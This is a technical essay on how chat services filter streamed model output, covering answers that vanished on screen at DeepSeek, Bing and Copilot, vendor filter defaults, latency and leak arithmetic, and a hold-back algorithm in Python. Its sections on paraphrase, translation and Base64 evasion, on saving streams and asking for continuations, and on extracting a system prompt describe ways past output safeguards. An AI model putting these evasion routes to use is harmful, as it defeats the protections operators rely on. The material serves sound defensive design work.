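Input filters may also have become less predictable since March 2025, at least for long prompts. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game with prompts of up to 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts. Moonshot's API for Kimi K3 accepted one of the largest prompts twice, then rejected the identical prompt as high risk ten times in a row.

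Two other projects used methods that would miss a streaming leak. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks refusals by OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models over time through their APIs, on the assumption that DeepSeek's API behaves like its chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) collected answers from real chat pages, but its software checked the page twice per second and saved it only after generation had ended. If a service had withdrawn an answer by then, the data would contain only the notice that replaced it.

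### DeepSeek answers that vanished on screen

Journalists noticed the behaviour some weeks before Ablove and colleagues measured it. DeepSeek became very popular in January 2025, and many new users asked it about subjects that China censors.

*DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, Fortune, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's chatbot typed out paragraphs on human rights violations in Xinjiang, then abruptly replaced them with a stock apology. It did the same when asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square. Meyer also ran a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop, and it answered questions on both subjects. This suggests that a filter on the hosted service deleted the answers, although the small model was not the same as the one online. *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre* (Tangermann, Futurism) describes a similar case from a Reddit user's screen recording.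 The user had asked about the well-known photograph of a man holding shopping bags in front of a column of tanks. DeepSeek began to explain the photograph, but the text disappeared moments later.

The most detailed account comes from Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, who tested the service in Chinese and English for the German broadcaster DW. In Chinese, DeepSeek mostly refused or repeated official positions. In English it often wrote a full answer first and then removed it:

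| Subject of the English question | Length of the answer | When it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state | 662 words | Within seconds |
| Taiwan's political parties | 630 to 780 words | Within two seconds |
| "Reeducation camps" in Xinjiang | 677 words | After two seconds |
| Tibet and the Dalai Lama | 800 words | Within two seconds |

In these four cases the verdict took effect only after the model had finished, so stopping the model could not have withheld any of the answer. The user could read the answer as the model wrote it, and a program could have saved all of it. The blocking was uneven, as it was in the later measurements. Answers of similar length about Taiwan's elections and diplomatic ties stayed on the page.

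DeepSeek could also block an answer partway through. Later in 2025, Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. When it asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, the names of several scientists appeared. The whole list vanished as soon as the letters "Liu" came up, the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, who won the Peace Prize in 2010. The filter seems to have reacted within a word or so, but the scientists' names had already been on the screen.

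Text was still disappearing from chat pages in late 2026. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) describes a test on 17 November in which nine models, four of them Chinese, were asked about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared and then vanished. In one session, DeepSeek was asked whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. Within seconds, the page displayed the model's reasoning and search results, including reports of accounts that platforms had closed. Like the press accounts from 2025, these are observations of the screen, so they don't show how much text the browser received beyond what it displayed.

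### Withdrawn answers at Microsoft and Google

The earliest well-known case comes from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Kevin Roose of The New York Times described a two-hour conversation with it in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* in February 2023. When Roose asked what it would do to satisfy its "shadow self", the chatbot wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes. Roose says, in a passage that Townhall quotes, that Microsoft's safety filter then appeared to replace the message with a generic error. According to BigDATAwire (2023), this happened twice in the conversation.

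A filter can withdraw harmless text in the same way. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes*, online by July 2024, describes a user who asked Microsoft's Copilot what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot correctly began to explain that the word expresses admiration, usually of someone's buttocks. It stopped mid-sentence, deleted what it had written and suggested a different topic.

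Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out the company's Gemini models, changed how it handled blocked answers around 11 March 2026, according to users on Google's developer forum. Before then, an answer that set off the filter stopped, and the text so far stayed on the page. Afterwards, the whole answer disappeared and a "content blocked" message replaced it. One user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* wrote that the text vanished too quickly for a screenshot. Another, in *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, said it disappeared after about a second.

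Google's replies left it unclear what had changed. In *Content blocked bug*, someone whom other users addressed as a Google representative attributed the behaviour to an update to the safety checks. In the other thread, someone replying from Google said they had not seen the change and that filtering seemed to be working as intended.

If the users are right, a block that used to only stop the response now causes a streaming leak, because the final response no longer includes the partial text. The page looks stricter than before, but the browser may be receiving just as much text. One user reported that a separate program connected to Google's API still displayed what the model had tried to write. Nobody in these discussions published a recording of the traffic, so we don't know how much text AI Studio sends before a block.

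In screen reports, an ordinary fault can also look exactly like a filter. In June 2026, Connell (2026) complained in *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error* that Microsoft's Copilot would reach the end of a response and then delete it, in every conversation, both in the browser and in the apps. Nguyen (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, linked these errors to a known service incident in which answers could begin normally and then disappear. As in the DeepSeek cases, the client had received text that the page later removed, but no filter had rejected it. A recording of the stream can help distinguish a fault from a filter if the service marks its blocks with an explicit filter error, as Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen did.

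## Choosing whether text is checked before or after it is sent

In most of the blocked answers described above, the service had sent text before its filter rejected it. A service can avoid this by keeping text on the server until the filter has passed it, but then the user has to wait. The wait may be long if the filter can judge only complete answers, but many filters can also judge part of an answer, which allows shorter waits.

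### What can leak under each design

In the most cautious design, the server collects the whole answer, runs the filter on it, and then sends either the answer or a notice. Filtered text cannot leak, because the server sends nothing until the check is finished. However, the user has to wait for both the full answer and the check, and the operator pays to generate blocked answers in full. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that instead stops unsafe answers early. On five sets of test questions, it saved between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe answer on average.

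A server can also check the answer in chunks, which here means runs of tokens that the filter judges together, not chunks of network data. The server collects each chunk and sends it if it passes. A rejected chunk never leaves the server, but earlier chunks already have. Suppose the office assistant writes that the safe is behind a painting in the lobby and then gives the code. The filter may pass the chunk with the location and reject the chunk with the code. The sentence about the painting has leaked if the page then replaces the whole answer with a notice, but not if the page keeps that sentence.

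Holding the whole answer and checking it in chunks are both forms of check before release, in which text goes out only after it passes the filter. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a version with the smallest possible chunk, in which the filter checks each token before the user gets it.

The alternative is to send text before checking it, as in the ten-token office example. The user hardly waits, but the client may already have the offending words by the time the check finishes.

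### Calculating the delay and the exposure

Let $C$ be the number of tokens in a chunk, $r$ the number of tokens the model generates per second, and $L$ the time the filter needs to judge a chunk. With check before release, the first chunk takes $C/r$ seconds to generate and $L$ seconds to check, so the user waits about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{C}{r} + L$$

With release before check, the worst case is a chunk whose very first token is part of the forbidden text. The server sends the whole chunk before the filter starts to judge it, and another $rL$ tokens while the filter is working:

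$$\text{exposure} \lesssim C + rL$$

The table assumes a model that generates a 600-token answer at a constant 50 tokens per second and a filter that takes 0.4 seconds for every check. It also assumes that the model keeps generating during each check and that the network adds no delay. The table measures time from the start of generation, so it excludes the half second for processing the prompt.

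| Design | Wait for the first text | Most text sent from the start of the rejected chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 12.4 seconds | None |
| Check before release, 200-token chunks | 4.4 seconds | None |
| Check before release, 50-token chunks | 1.4 seconds | None |
| Release before check, 200-token chunks | 0.02 seconds | 220 tokens |
| Release before check, 50-token chunks | 0.02 seconds | 70 tokens |

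The last column doesn't count earlier chunks that passed the filter. Under release before check, 420 tokens leak if the filter rejects the second 200-token chunk and the page then withdraws the whole answer.

The worst case is also fairly rare. If the forbidden text is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk, the server sends an average of about 120 tokens from the start of that text onward when chunks are 200 tokens long, and about 45 when they are 50 tokens long.

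Chunk size matters more than filter speed in these examples. Halving the check time to 0.2 seconds would reduce the exposure by only 10 tokens and the delay by 0.2 seconds. The assumed 0.4 seconds is also fairly slow. Microsoft estimates that its filters add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check. With a 0.1-second check, a 50-token chunk would reach the user after 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model to generate the text.

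Checking text before release delays the first text much more than the last. With 50-token chunks, the first three chunks arrive after 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4 seconds, and the answer is complete after 12.4 seconds instead of 12. Someone who reads four words per second needs about nine seconds to read a chunk of about 38 words, so the next chunk arrives long before they finish.

A server could make the first chunk small and the later ones larger. With a first chunk of 50 tokens and later chunks of 200, the first chunk would arrive after 1.4 seconds and the second after 5.4, while the user was still reading the first. The filter would have only 50 tokens to check at the start of the answer, which may make it less accurate there.

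### Filters that fall behind the model

Both formulas assume that the filter finishes each chunk before the next one is ready, so $L$ must not exceed $C/r$. Otherwise unchecked text piles up. The user then waits longer and longer if text is checked before release, and the exposure grows if text is released before it is checked.

The delay also depends on whether the model keeps writing during a check. Yu and colleagues compared three arrangements in a simulation, using answers of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and a filter that took 36 milliseconds per check. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for each of 16 checks added 576 milliseconds. When the model wrote the next chunk during each check, the added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second, because only the last check ran after the model had finished writing. At 320 tokens per second,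 the model wrote each chunk slightly faster than the filter could check it, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

Checking very small chunks can delay the response if the filter is slow. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, lets developers set how often its filter checks an agent's output. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives the default interval as 50 characters, or about 12 tokens of English, which the model in the example would write in a quarter of a second. A filter that took 0.1 seconds per check would easily keep up, but one that took 0.4 seconds and ran its 48 or so checks one after another would need over 19 seconds for the 600-token answer.

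Some newer filters are fast enough to judge every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured seven of their own, running on the same kind of hardware as the model they were checking. If a verdict takes $t$ milliseconds and the model needs $g$ milliseconds per token, the number of extra tokens that go out before a block is

$$\max\left(0, \left\lceil \frac{t}{g} \right\rceil - 1\right)$$

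The brackets mean rounding up. Their filters took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, while the faster of two Llama models took 9.8 milliseconds per token and the slower one took 99.2. The formula therefore gives zero extra tokens for every pairing. A filter that took 400 milliseconds to check the output of a model that took 20 milliseconds per token would let 19 extra tokens through.

Zero is optimistic for a real service. The formula excludes the token that caused the block, which the server has already sent. It also uses averages, and the slowest filter had only 0.3 milliseconds to spare with the faster model, so some verdicts would probably come too late. In their accuracy tests, Kavumba and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, and waiting for the second verdict would leak at least one more token. Running the filter on another server would add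 a network round trip.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes another filter that judges each token while the model generates the next. The filter took 23.7 milliseconds per step when checking 64 answers at once. A model that generates 50 tokens per second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so the filter would slowly fall behind unless it sometimes read several tokens in one step. By the end of a 600-token answer, it would be about 94 tokens behind. If text were checked before it was sent, the last word would arrive 2.2 seconds late.

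### Azure OpenAI's default and asynchronous filters

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, can check text before or after sending it, and checks before by default. It collects text in a buffer, runs the filters on it, and sends either the text or an error, repeating this until the answer ends. The client gets the text in chunks instead of token by token.

The other mode is the asynchronous filter, which sends tokens immediately and checks them in the background. When it finds a violation, it stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 250 tokens of English. This is slightly more than the 220 tokens in the example with 200-token chunks.

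Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older guide, lists the asynchronous filter as a preview for approved customers only. Microsoft has since opened the filter to all customers. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools or creative writing assistants whose developers can remove text after it is sent. It also warns that its copyright protection for customers might not cover text that the filter flags as protected material after the text is sent.

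Developers may switch modes without thinking of it as a safety decision. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming library, says some users report fixing slow, chunky streaming with the asynchronous filter. It also suggests a function that smooths the incoming text. If the only problem is that text arrives in lumps, smoothing is the safer fix because the text is still checked before it is sent.

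### A blocked song lyric, event by event

Microsoft's sample of a blocked answer, the request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", shows how late an asynchronous verdict can be. These are the events in order:

| Event | Text | Filter result |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | The prompt is safe in all four harm categories |
| Next, one per token | "Hey", " Jude", "," and so on | None yet |
| After the last text | None | Characters 65 to 1,056 are safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence |
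| Immediately after that | None | Characters 65 to 1,056 contain protected text; the finish reason is "content_filter" |
| Last | None | A marker that ends the stream |

The positions are counted from the beginning of the prompt, not the song. In both of Microsoft's sample streams, the first position is 30 more than the length of the prompt as written in the request. So character 65 is probably where the answer begins, and the verdict covers all 991 characters of it. At 50 tokens per second, the user would have been reading for about five seconds.

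The event that marks the text as safe is easy to misread because it covers only the four harm categories, and the lyrics filter had not yet finished. The event's `check_offset` field gives the position up to which all the filters have finished. In this event it is still 65, so Microsoft had not fully checked any of the answer. A client has to use this field, not the word "safe", to determine which text is final. A developer's own server could also hold text back until `check_offset` has moved past it, so that the browser would receive text only after it had been checked.

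In Microsoft's other sample, an answer about colour that passes the filters, the event with the finish reason "stop" arrives before the last filter result. A client that closes the connection when it receives "stop" would miss that result, and if the result were a rejection, the page would keep showing the rejected text.

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists the filter for song lyrics and other known text as on by default. With default streaming, Azure would run this filter before releasing each buffer. Part of a song might still reach the client if an early chunk were too short for the filter to recognise, but the chunk that caused the block would not.

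### How Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI set their defaults

Amazon Bedrock has the same two modes as Azure. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default is synchronous mode, in which Bedrock checks one or more chunks before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks only those that come after it has found a violation. Developers choose the mode with a single setting, `streamProcessingMode`, according to AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*.

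Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces details such as phone numbers with placeholders and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. It has to happen before the text is sent, so a service that relies on masking needs synchronous mode.

The settings in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to language model applications, need the most care of any product's. By default, it holds the whole answer. If a developer has set up output filters and tries to stream without enabling streaming for them, the program returns an error. Once the developer enables it, `stream_first` defaults to true, so the client gets text before the filters have checked it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the default chunk size as 200 tokens, with the last 50 tokens of each chunk repeated as context for the next check.

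NVIDIA describes this mode in two different ways. In the configuration guide, the program waits until it has 200 tokens, sends them all, and then runs the filters. In NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a blog post about the same feature, the program sends each token as the model generates it and collects a copy for the filters. With the speeds used above, these descriptions lead to very different results:

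| Setting, with 200-token chunks | Wait for the first text | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|
| `stream_first` true, as in the guide | 4 seconds | 200 tokens |
| `stream_first` true, as in the blog post | 0.02 seconds | 220 tokens |
| `stream_first` false | 4.4 seconds | None |

If the guide is right, the default saves 0.4 seconds but exposes up to 200 tokens, which is hard to justify. The maximum is 200 rather than 220 because, in the guide's description, the program finishes the check before it sends the next chunk. A developer can find out which description fits their version by timing the first few events with curl.

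NVIDIA also suggests a low-latency configuration, which sends 50-token chunks before checking them, and a safety-first configuration, which checks 300-token chunks before sending them. With the safety-first configuration, the first text would take 6.4 seconds to arrive. The larger chunks give the filter more context but aren't needed to prevent a leak, since setting `stream_first` to false keeps a rejected chunk on the server whatever its size. In the blog post, NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for filters that look for invented facts, and warns that 128-token chunks may miss violations spread over more than one chunk.

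An OpenAI library, also called Guardrails, offers only the two extremes. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default in which every check finishes before the user sees anything. With streaming on, checks of the user's input still run first, but the answer goes to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters, and warns that forbidden content may appear briefly.

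OpenAI can return moderation scores with an answer, which it describes as signals for the application's own policy. The scores don't filter the text themselves, and OpenAI notes that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. To check a whole answer before showing it, a developer can request it without streaming and read the scores first. The code has to handle failed checks, which return an error in place of the scores.

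Portkey, a gateway that forwards requests to model providers, checks streamed answers later than any of the products above. It forwards the entire stream, including the marker that ends it, then runs the output checks and sends the results in one more event. The client therefore receives the whole answer even if it fails the checks, however fast the filter is. A client that stops reading at the end marker will not learn that the answer failed.

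| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Checks each buffered chunk before release | Sends tokens at once; verdict within about 1,000 characters |
| Amazon Bedrock | Checks one or more chunks before release | Sends chunks at once; no masking |
| NeMo Guardrails | Holds the whole answer; once streaming is enabled, sends before checking | Checks each chunk before release |
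| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Holds the whole answer | Sends the answer at once and checks in parallel |

All four defaults are safe, but the first change a developer is likely to make for speed introduces a risk. In NeMo Guardrails and OpenAI's library, turning on streaming also causes text to be sent before it is checked.

### Holding the whole answer and replaying it

A service can hold the whole answer and still make it look like a stream. Assuncao (2026), in *Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting*, describes this for public question boxes on websites, where anyone can ask something without logging in:

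1. The model streams its answer to the server, which stores the deltas in memory and forwards none of them.
2. When the answer is complete, the server joins the deltas and checks the full text in two ways at once, with fixed text patterns and with a classifier (a model trained to recognise harmful content).
3. If the text passes, or the classifier flags it only mildly, the server sends the stored deltas one by one, in the same small pieces as before.
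4. If the text fails, the client receives none of it, but the server keeps the exchange as labelled training data.

This works only if the server does the holding, because deltas that wait in the browser have already leaked.

The replay of a clean answer looks like an ordinary stream, but the user must first wait through a pause, so Assuncao's claim that a clean answer looks no different is only partly true. For the 600-token answer, the pause is 12.4 seconds. If the server then replays the text at its original speed, the last word arrives after 24.4 seconds, about twice as long as an ordinary stream would take. At four times the original speed, the replay takes 3 seconds and the total is 15.4 seconds. The replay adds nothing to safety, so a service can run it at any speed or skip it.

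The wait is much shorter for short answers. A 60-token reply about opening hours would take 1.2 seconds to write and 0.4 to check, so the user would wait 1.6 seconds. The design therefore suits a help box with a strict limit on answer length. For long answers, the page needs to show some sign of progress, and the server may need to send keep-alive comments during the pause.

Assuncao also claims an absolute guarantee that nothing leaks, but in the same design the service keeps running when a safety component fails. If the classifier breaks down and the server releases answers anyway, users may receive text that a working filter would have rejected. Azure has the same weakness, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anyone who builds a system that checks text before release has to decide what the server does when the classifier returns no verdict, and for dangerous material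 or secrets it should send nothing.

### Weighing speed against exposure

The main argument for sending text before checking it is that checking first delays every user, while a leak can happen only when the filter rejects an answer. In the test with company reports described earlier, filters blocked about one attempt in 1,300. At that rate, checking 50-token chunks before release would make 1,300 users wait 1.4 seconds each, about half an hour in total, for every leak it prevented. That total wait is probably too long if the filter stops a writing assistant from swearing, but easily justified if it protects customers' bank details.

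In a blog post, NVIDIA recommends streaming for customer support agents because waits add up when an application calls a model several times for one request, and users judge speed largely by when the first word appears. NVIDIA also says that objectionable text may already have reached the user, and that handling this is up to the application.

The average is misleading, however, when people are trying to extract forbidden text. They can save the stream, so a notice on the page doesn't stop them, and they can ask again. If each attempt exposes up to 70 tokens and they can get the model to continue from where the last answer stopped, nine attempts might collect a 600-token answer. Even a small exposure can be serious, because a password or a home address fits into 20 tokens, and a filter with a delay of 0.4 seconds lets that many through even if it reads every token.

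The speed advantage of release before check also shrinks as filters improve. With 10-token chunks and the 36-millisecond filter that Yu and colleagues used, check before release would delay the first text by about a quarter of a second, which few users would notice. Release before check is noticeably faster mainly when the filter is slow or needs a long stretch of text to judge reliably. A team that finds check before release too slow should therefore try smaller chunks or a faster filter before giving up the protection.

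A service can check some kinds of content before release and others after it, as in the system described in the patent document *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering*. A customer might want hate speech blocked in advance but accept having profanity removed after it appears. Each detector can have its own chunk size, for example 5 tokens for profanity and 20 for factual errors. Only the detectors that run before release add to the wait. When the answer is complete, the system checks all of it again and may change what is on the screen, so the detectors that run after release still depend on the client to remove text.

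A provider can also delay streams for only some users. When OpenAI suspects that a user of its API may be breaking its rules, it can delay that user's streams while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins only if the answer passes; otherwise, the request stops and the user receives no tokens. Because the delay applies only after a user comes under suspicion, their first harmful answer may still be streamed without it.

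### Which design suits which use

The settings below are starting points for a model that generates about 50 tokens per second.

| Use | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that could help someone cause serious harm, such as detailed biology or chemistry | Hold the whole answer, and send nothing if the check fails to run | Even part of an answer may be useful to an attacker, who can save the stream |
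| Assistant with access to passwords, door codes or customer records | Check before release, with masking; hold the whole answer if it is short | A secret can fit into a few tokens |
| Public question box with short answers | Hold the whole answer, then replay it quickly | The wait is only a second or two, and anyone can try to misuse it |
| Customer chatbot in a bank, hospital or similar business | Check before release, in chunks of about 50 tokens | The first text arrives in under two seconds |
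| General chat with long answers | Check before release, with a small first chunk and larger later ones | Users rarely wait after the first chunk |
| Any service, for users suspected of abuse | Hold the whole answer | Other users keep their normal speed |
| Internal coding tool or creative writing assistant with no access to secrets | Release before check, in small chunks, if the client can remove text | A brief exposure does little harm |
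| Filter for tone, profanity or staying on topic | Release before check | Every user would feel the delay, and a leak is mostly an embarrassment |

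## Checking text that is not yet finished

A filter that checks an answer chunk by chunk can pass every chunk of an answer it would reject as a whole. Suppose the office assistant must not give away the safe's code, 7391. It writes "The lobby is room 73 and the archive is room 91" in one chunk and "Put the two room numbers together to open the safe" in the next. The first chunk doesn't mention the safe and the second contains no digits, but anyone who reads both can work out the code.

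The start of an answer can also look more harmful than the full answer would. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the answer there will cut off some harmless chemistry, but waiting for more text will sometimes let part of a working procedure through.

### When a beginning is safe to send

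A filter that judges whole answers either leaves the answer intact or makes the final response empty. Suppose the model has written the beginning of an answer, $p$, and the service is about to send some of it.

1. The client keeps whatever it receives, so the service has to decide before it knows the rest of the answer.
2. If even one possible continuation of $p$ would fail the filter, the model may write that continuation. The client would then hold text that the final response withholds.
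3. If every possible continuation would pass, nothing the model writes later can turn the text into a leak.

The service can therefore get exactly the same results as the whole-answer filter only if it waits until every possible continuation would pass. It can then send the rest of the answer unchecked.

Most filters don't reach that point until the answer ends. The filter in the ten-token example rejects any answer with three consecutive digits of a code. Even if the first 590 tokens of an answer are harmless, the model could still write "739" in the last ten. If the last token can change the verdict on the whole answer, the service can't send anything early without risk.

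A service can relax this condition if, when it rejects a response, it removes only the forbidden passage and what follows. It can then send text as soon as no continuation could make that text part of a forbidden passage.

It can also accept a small risk. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so the "possible" continuations include many that it would practically never write. What matters in practice is the probability that the filter will reject the finished answer $y$, given its beginning:

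$$\rho(p) = \Pr(\text{filter rejects } y \mid y \text{ begins with } p)$$

Exact agreement requires $\rho(p) = 0$. A service that starts sending only when $\rho(p)$ is below 0.01 will later reject fewer than one in 100 of the answers it starts sending, if its estimates are right. Nobody can calculate $\rho(p)$ exactly, but some of the classifiers described below estimate it.

### Blocking a known string

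The problem has an exact solution when the filter has to block a known string of $m$ characters and the final response keeps the text before it. After each delta, the server finds the longest suffix of its unsent text that could be the start of the string, holds that suffix back, and sends everything before it. The suffix has at most $m - 1$ characters, because with $m$ characters it would be the whole string.

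Take the invented password "BLUE-HERON-42", which has 13 characters, and a model that writes "The code is BLUE-HERON-42." in three deltas:

| Delta | Unsent text | Server sends | Server holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The code is BL" | "The code is BL" | "The code is " | "BL" |
| "UE-HERON" | "BLUE-HERON" | Nothing | "BLUE-HERON" |
| "-42." | "BLUE-HERON-42." | Nothing | Everything; the filter blocks the answer |

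A filter that searched each delta separately would miss the password and send all three deltas, just as it would have missed "Opium" in Kimi's traffic. If the second delta had been "UE-HERONS nest", the held text could no longer have become the password, so the server would have sent all of it at once.

This Python function does the same for any string:

```python
def screen(deltas, secret):
    held = ""
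    for delta in deltas:
        held += delta
        found = held.find(secret)
        if found != -1:
            yield held[:found]
            return
        keep = min(len(held), len(secret) - 1)
        while keep and not secret.startswith(held[-keep:]):
            keep -= 1
        yield held[:len(held) - keep]
        held = held[len(held) - keep:]
    yield held
```

The `while` loop is easy to get wrong. Suppose the secret is "7739" and the model writes "77739" one digit at a time. After the third 7, the unsent text is "777", which cannot be the start of the secret. The function sends only the first 7 and keeps "77", which can. If it sent all three digits, it would have only "39" left to check and would miss the match.

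For this password, the server never holds more than 12 characters, or about three tokens, so the delay is at most about 0.06 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Most of the time it holds nothing. With several secrets, it holds the longest piece of text that could begin any of them.

If the forbidden text has a known start and end but no fixed length, the server may have to hold much more. *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, a component for the Drupal content management system, replaces everything between two markers, such as "[SENSITIVE]" and "[/SENSITIVE]", with a short notice. It passes text through until it finds the start marker, then collects everything up to the stop marker. Part of a start marker may reach the user if it arrives in two deltas, but the marker isn't secret. By default the filter collects at most 8,192 bytes, roughly 2,000 tokens of English. If the stop marker hasn't arrived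 by then, it sends the notice and resets its buffer. After the reset, it may treat the rest of the marked section as ordinary text, so it's worth testing with a section longer than the limit. The filter also relies on the model writing both markers correctly.

### Paraphrases, translations and encodings

The exact method guarantees only that one sequence of characters never reaches the client. A model can give away the password in many other ways. It could write "the blue wading bird, in capitals, then forty-two", translate the words into Spanish, or spell them backwards. In Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, the password becomes "QkxVRS1IRVJPTi00Mg==". A user who knows or suspects there is a filter only has to ask for a form that the developer didn't expect.

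Developers can catch some of these variants by converting text to a standard form before the search, for example by ignoring case and removing spaces. This can lengthen the hold-back. If the filter ignores spaces, "B L U E" might be the start of the password, even with fifty spaces between the letters, so the limit of $m - 1$ no longer applies to the text as written. No list of conversions covers every paraphrase, so the filter has to judge what the text means to catch the rest.

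### Catching a leaked system prompt

Companies often want to protect a much longer text, the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions to the model. In Better ISMS's *SSE Redaction* (2026), a company that sells an assistant for information security teams describes how it tries to catch such a leak partway through:

1. The developer picks distinctive phrases from different parts of the system prompt.
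2. While the answer streams to the user, the server also collects it and searches the collected text for these phrases at regular intervals.
3. If it finds enough of them, it raises an error that ends the stream.
4. It then tells the client to replace the text with a refusal, and replaces the stored copy as well.

Searching for short phrases from the prompt is more robust than searching for the whole prompt, because a changed line break would defeat the whole-prompt search but prevent only one phrase from matching. Better ISMS also calls the short-phrase search robust against paraphrase, but the reason it gives, that models usually repeat their instructions word for word, only suggests that paraphrase is uncommon. An attacker who asks for a French translation would probably evade the search.

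Waiting for several phrases to appear before ending the stream reduces false alarms but guarantees a leak. If the phrases are 300 characters apart and the server waits for three of them, an attacker who extracts the prompt in order will have at least 600 characters before the stream ends. Better ISMS acknowledges that text is visible for a few seconds, but describes it as too incomplete to be reliable. This is optimistic, since an attacker who saves the stream can ask for the rest.

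For a time, the company's system didn't stop any leaks. The check ran inside a block of code meant to skip badly formed events. When the check raised its error, that block logged it as a parsing problem and went on to the next event. The logs showed repeated detections while the server sent the whole prompt to the client and saved it in the database. The tests had passed because they ran in Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, where the error happened to get through. In production the company used a different program, Deno, where the block caught the error. The company fixed the problem with a single line that passes this type of error on.

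### What overlapping chunks catch

Checking text in chunks gives a filter more context for judging meaning, but a forbidden passage may be split across two chunks. Some filters therefore include the end of the previous chunk in each check, as NeMo Guardrails does by default.

Suppose each check covers 200 new tokens plus the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. If a forbidden passage crosses a chunk boundary, the next check contains all of it as long as no more than 50 of its tokens come before the boundary. At least one of its tokens must come after the boundary, so any passage of up to 51 tokens appears whole in at least one check.

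The filter can still miss passages longer than the overlap. If 60 tokens of an 80-token passage come before the boundary, the first check doesn't include the last 20 tokens and the second doesn't include the first 10. When the passage is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk, the overlap reduces the chance of such a split from 39.5% to 14.5%. The filter may still catch a split passage by recognising the larger part.

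An overlap of this size would not help if a recipe named one ingredient at token 20 and another at token 400. To connect them, the filter would have to reread the answer from the start at every check. For a 600-token answer checked every 50 tokens, it would read 3,900 tokens in total, 6.5 times the length of the answer.

Overlap alone also doesn't prevent a leak, even if the service checks each chunk before sending it. By the time the filter detects a passage that crosses a boundary, the server has already sent up to 50 tokens of it with the previous chunk. To prevent this, the server has to hold back as many tokens as it repeats in the next check. It would then send 150 tokens after the first check passes and hold the last 50 until the next check passes.

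### Why whole-answer classifiers fail on beginnings

A classifier that developers have trained only on complete answers tends to do badly on incomplete ones. Li and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models that they turned into classifiers. They trained each model on complete answers, then applied it to the growing text at every token. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters, along with those for their own classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor:

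| Classifier | Text it judged | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Complete answer | 6.7% | 7.7% | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Growing text | 36.8% | 1.6% | 78.6 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Growing text | 2.3% | 2.8% | 97.5 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. When the ordinary classifier checked answers as they grew, it flagged more than a third of the harmless ones.

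A streaming classifier has many chances to make a mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several such classifiers, counts an answer as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag 5.8% of harmless 600-token answers. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Most streaming classifiers therefore wait for more than one suspicious token.

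They also have to judge a response without the later text that would show whether it is harmful. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as the reason they block sensitive but harmless text and miss some answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues built FineHarm to train a classifier on incomplete text, which required knowing which parts of an answer were harmful. The dataset has about 29,000 prompts with answers, 12,837 of them harmful. Some answers came from an existing dataset, and a language model without safety training wrote others. Three moderation tools voted on whether each new answer was harmful. A language model then labelled each sentence. In the harmful sentences, the researchers marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words like "of" and "the" unmarked.

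This is a crude way to label tokens, but it worked better than the two alternatives tested. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave to each word. The other asked a strong model to delete the harmful words.

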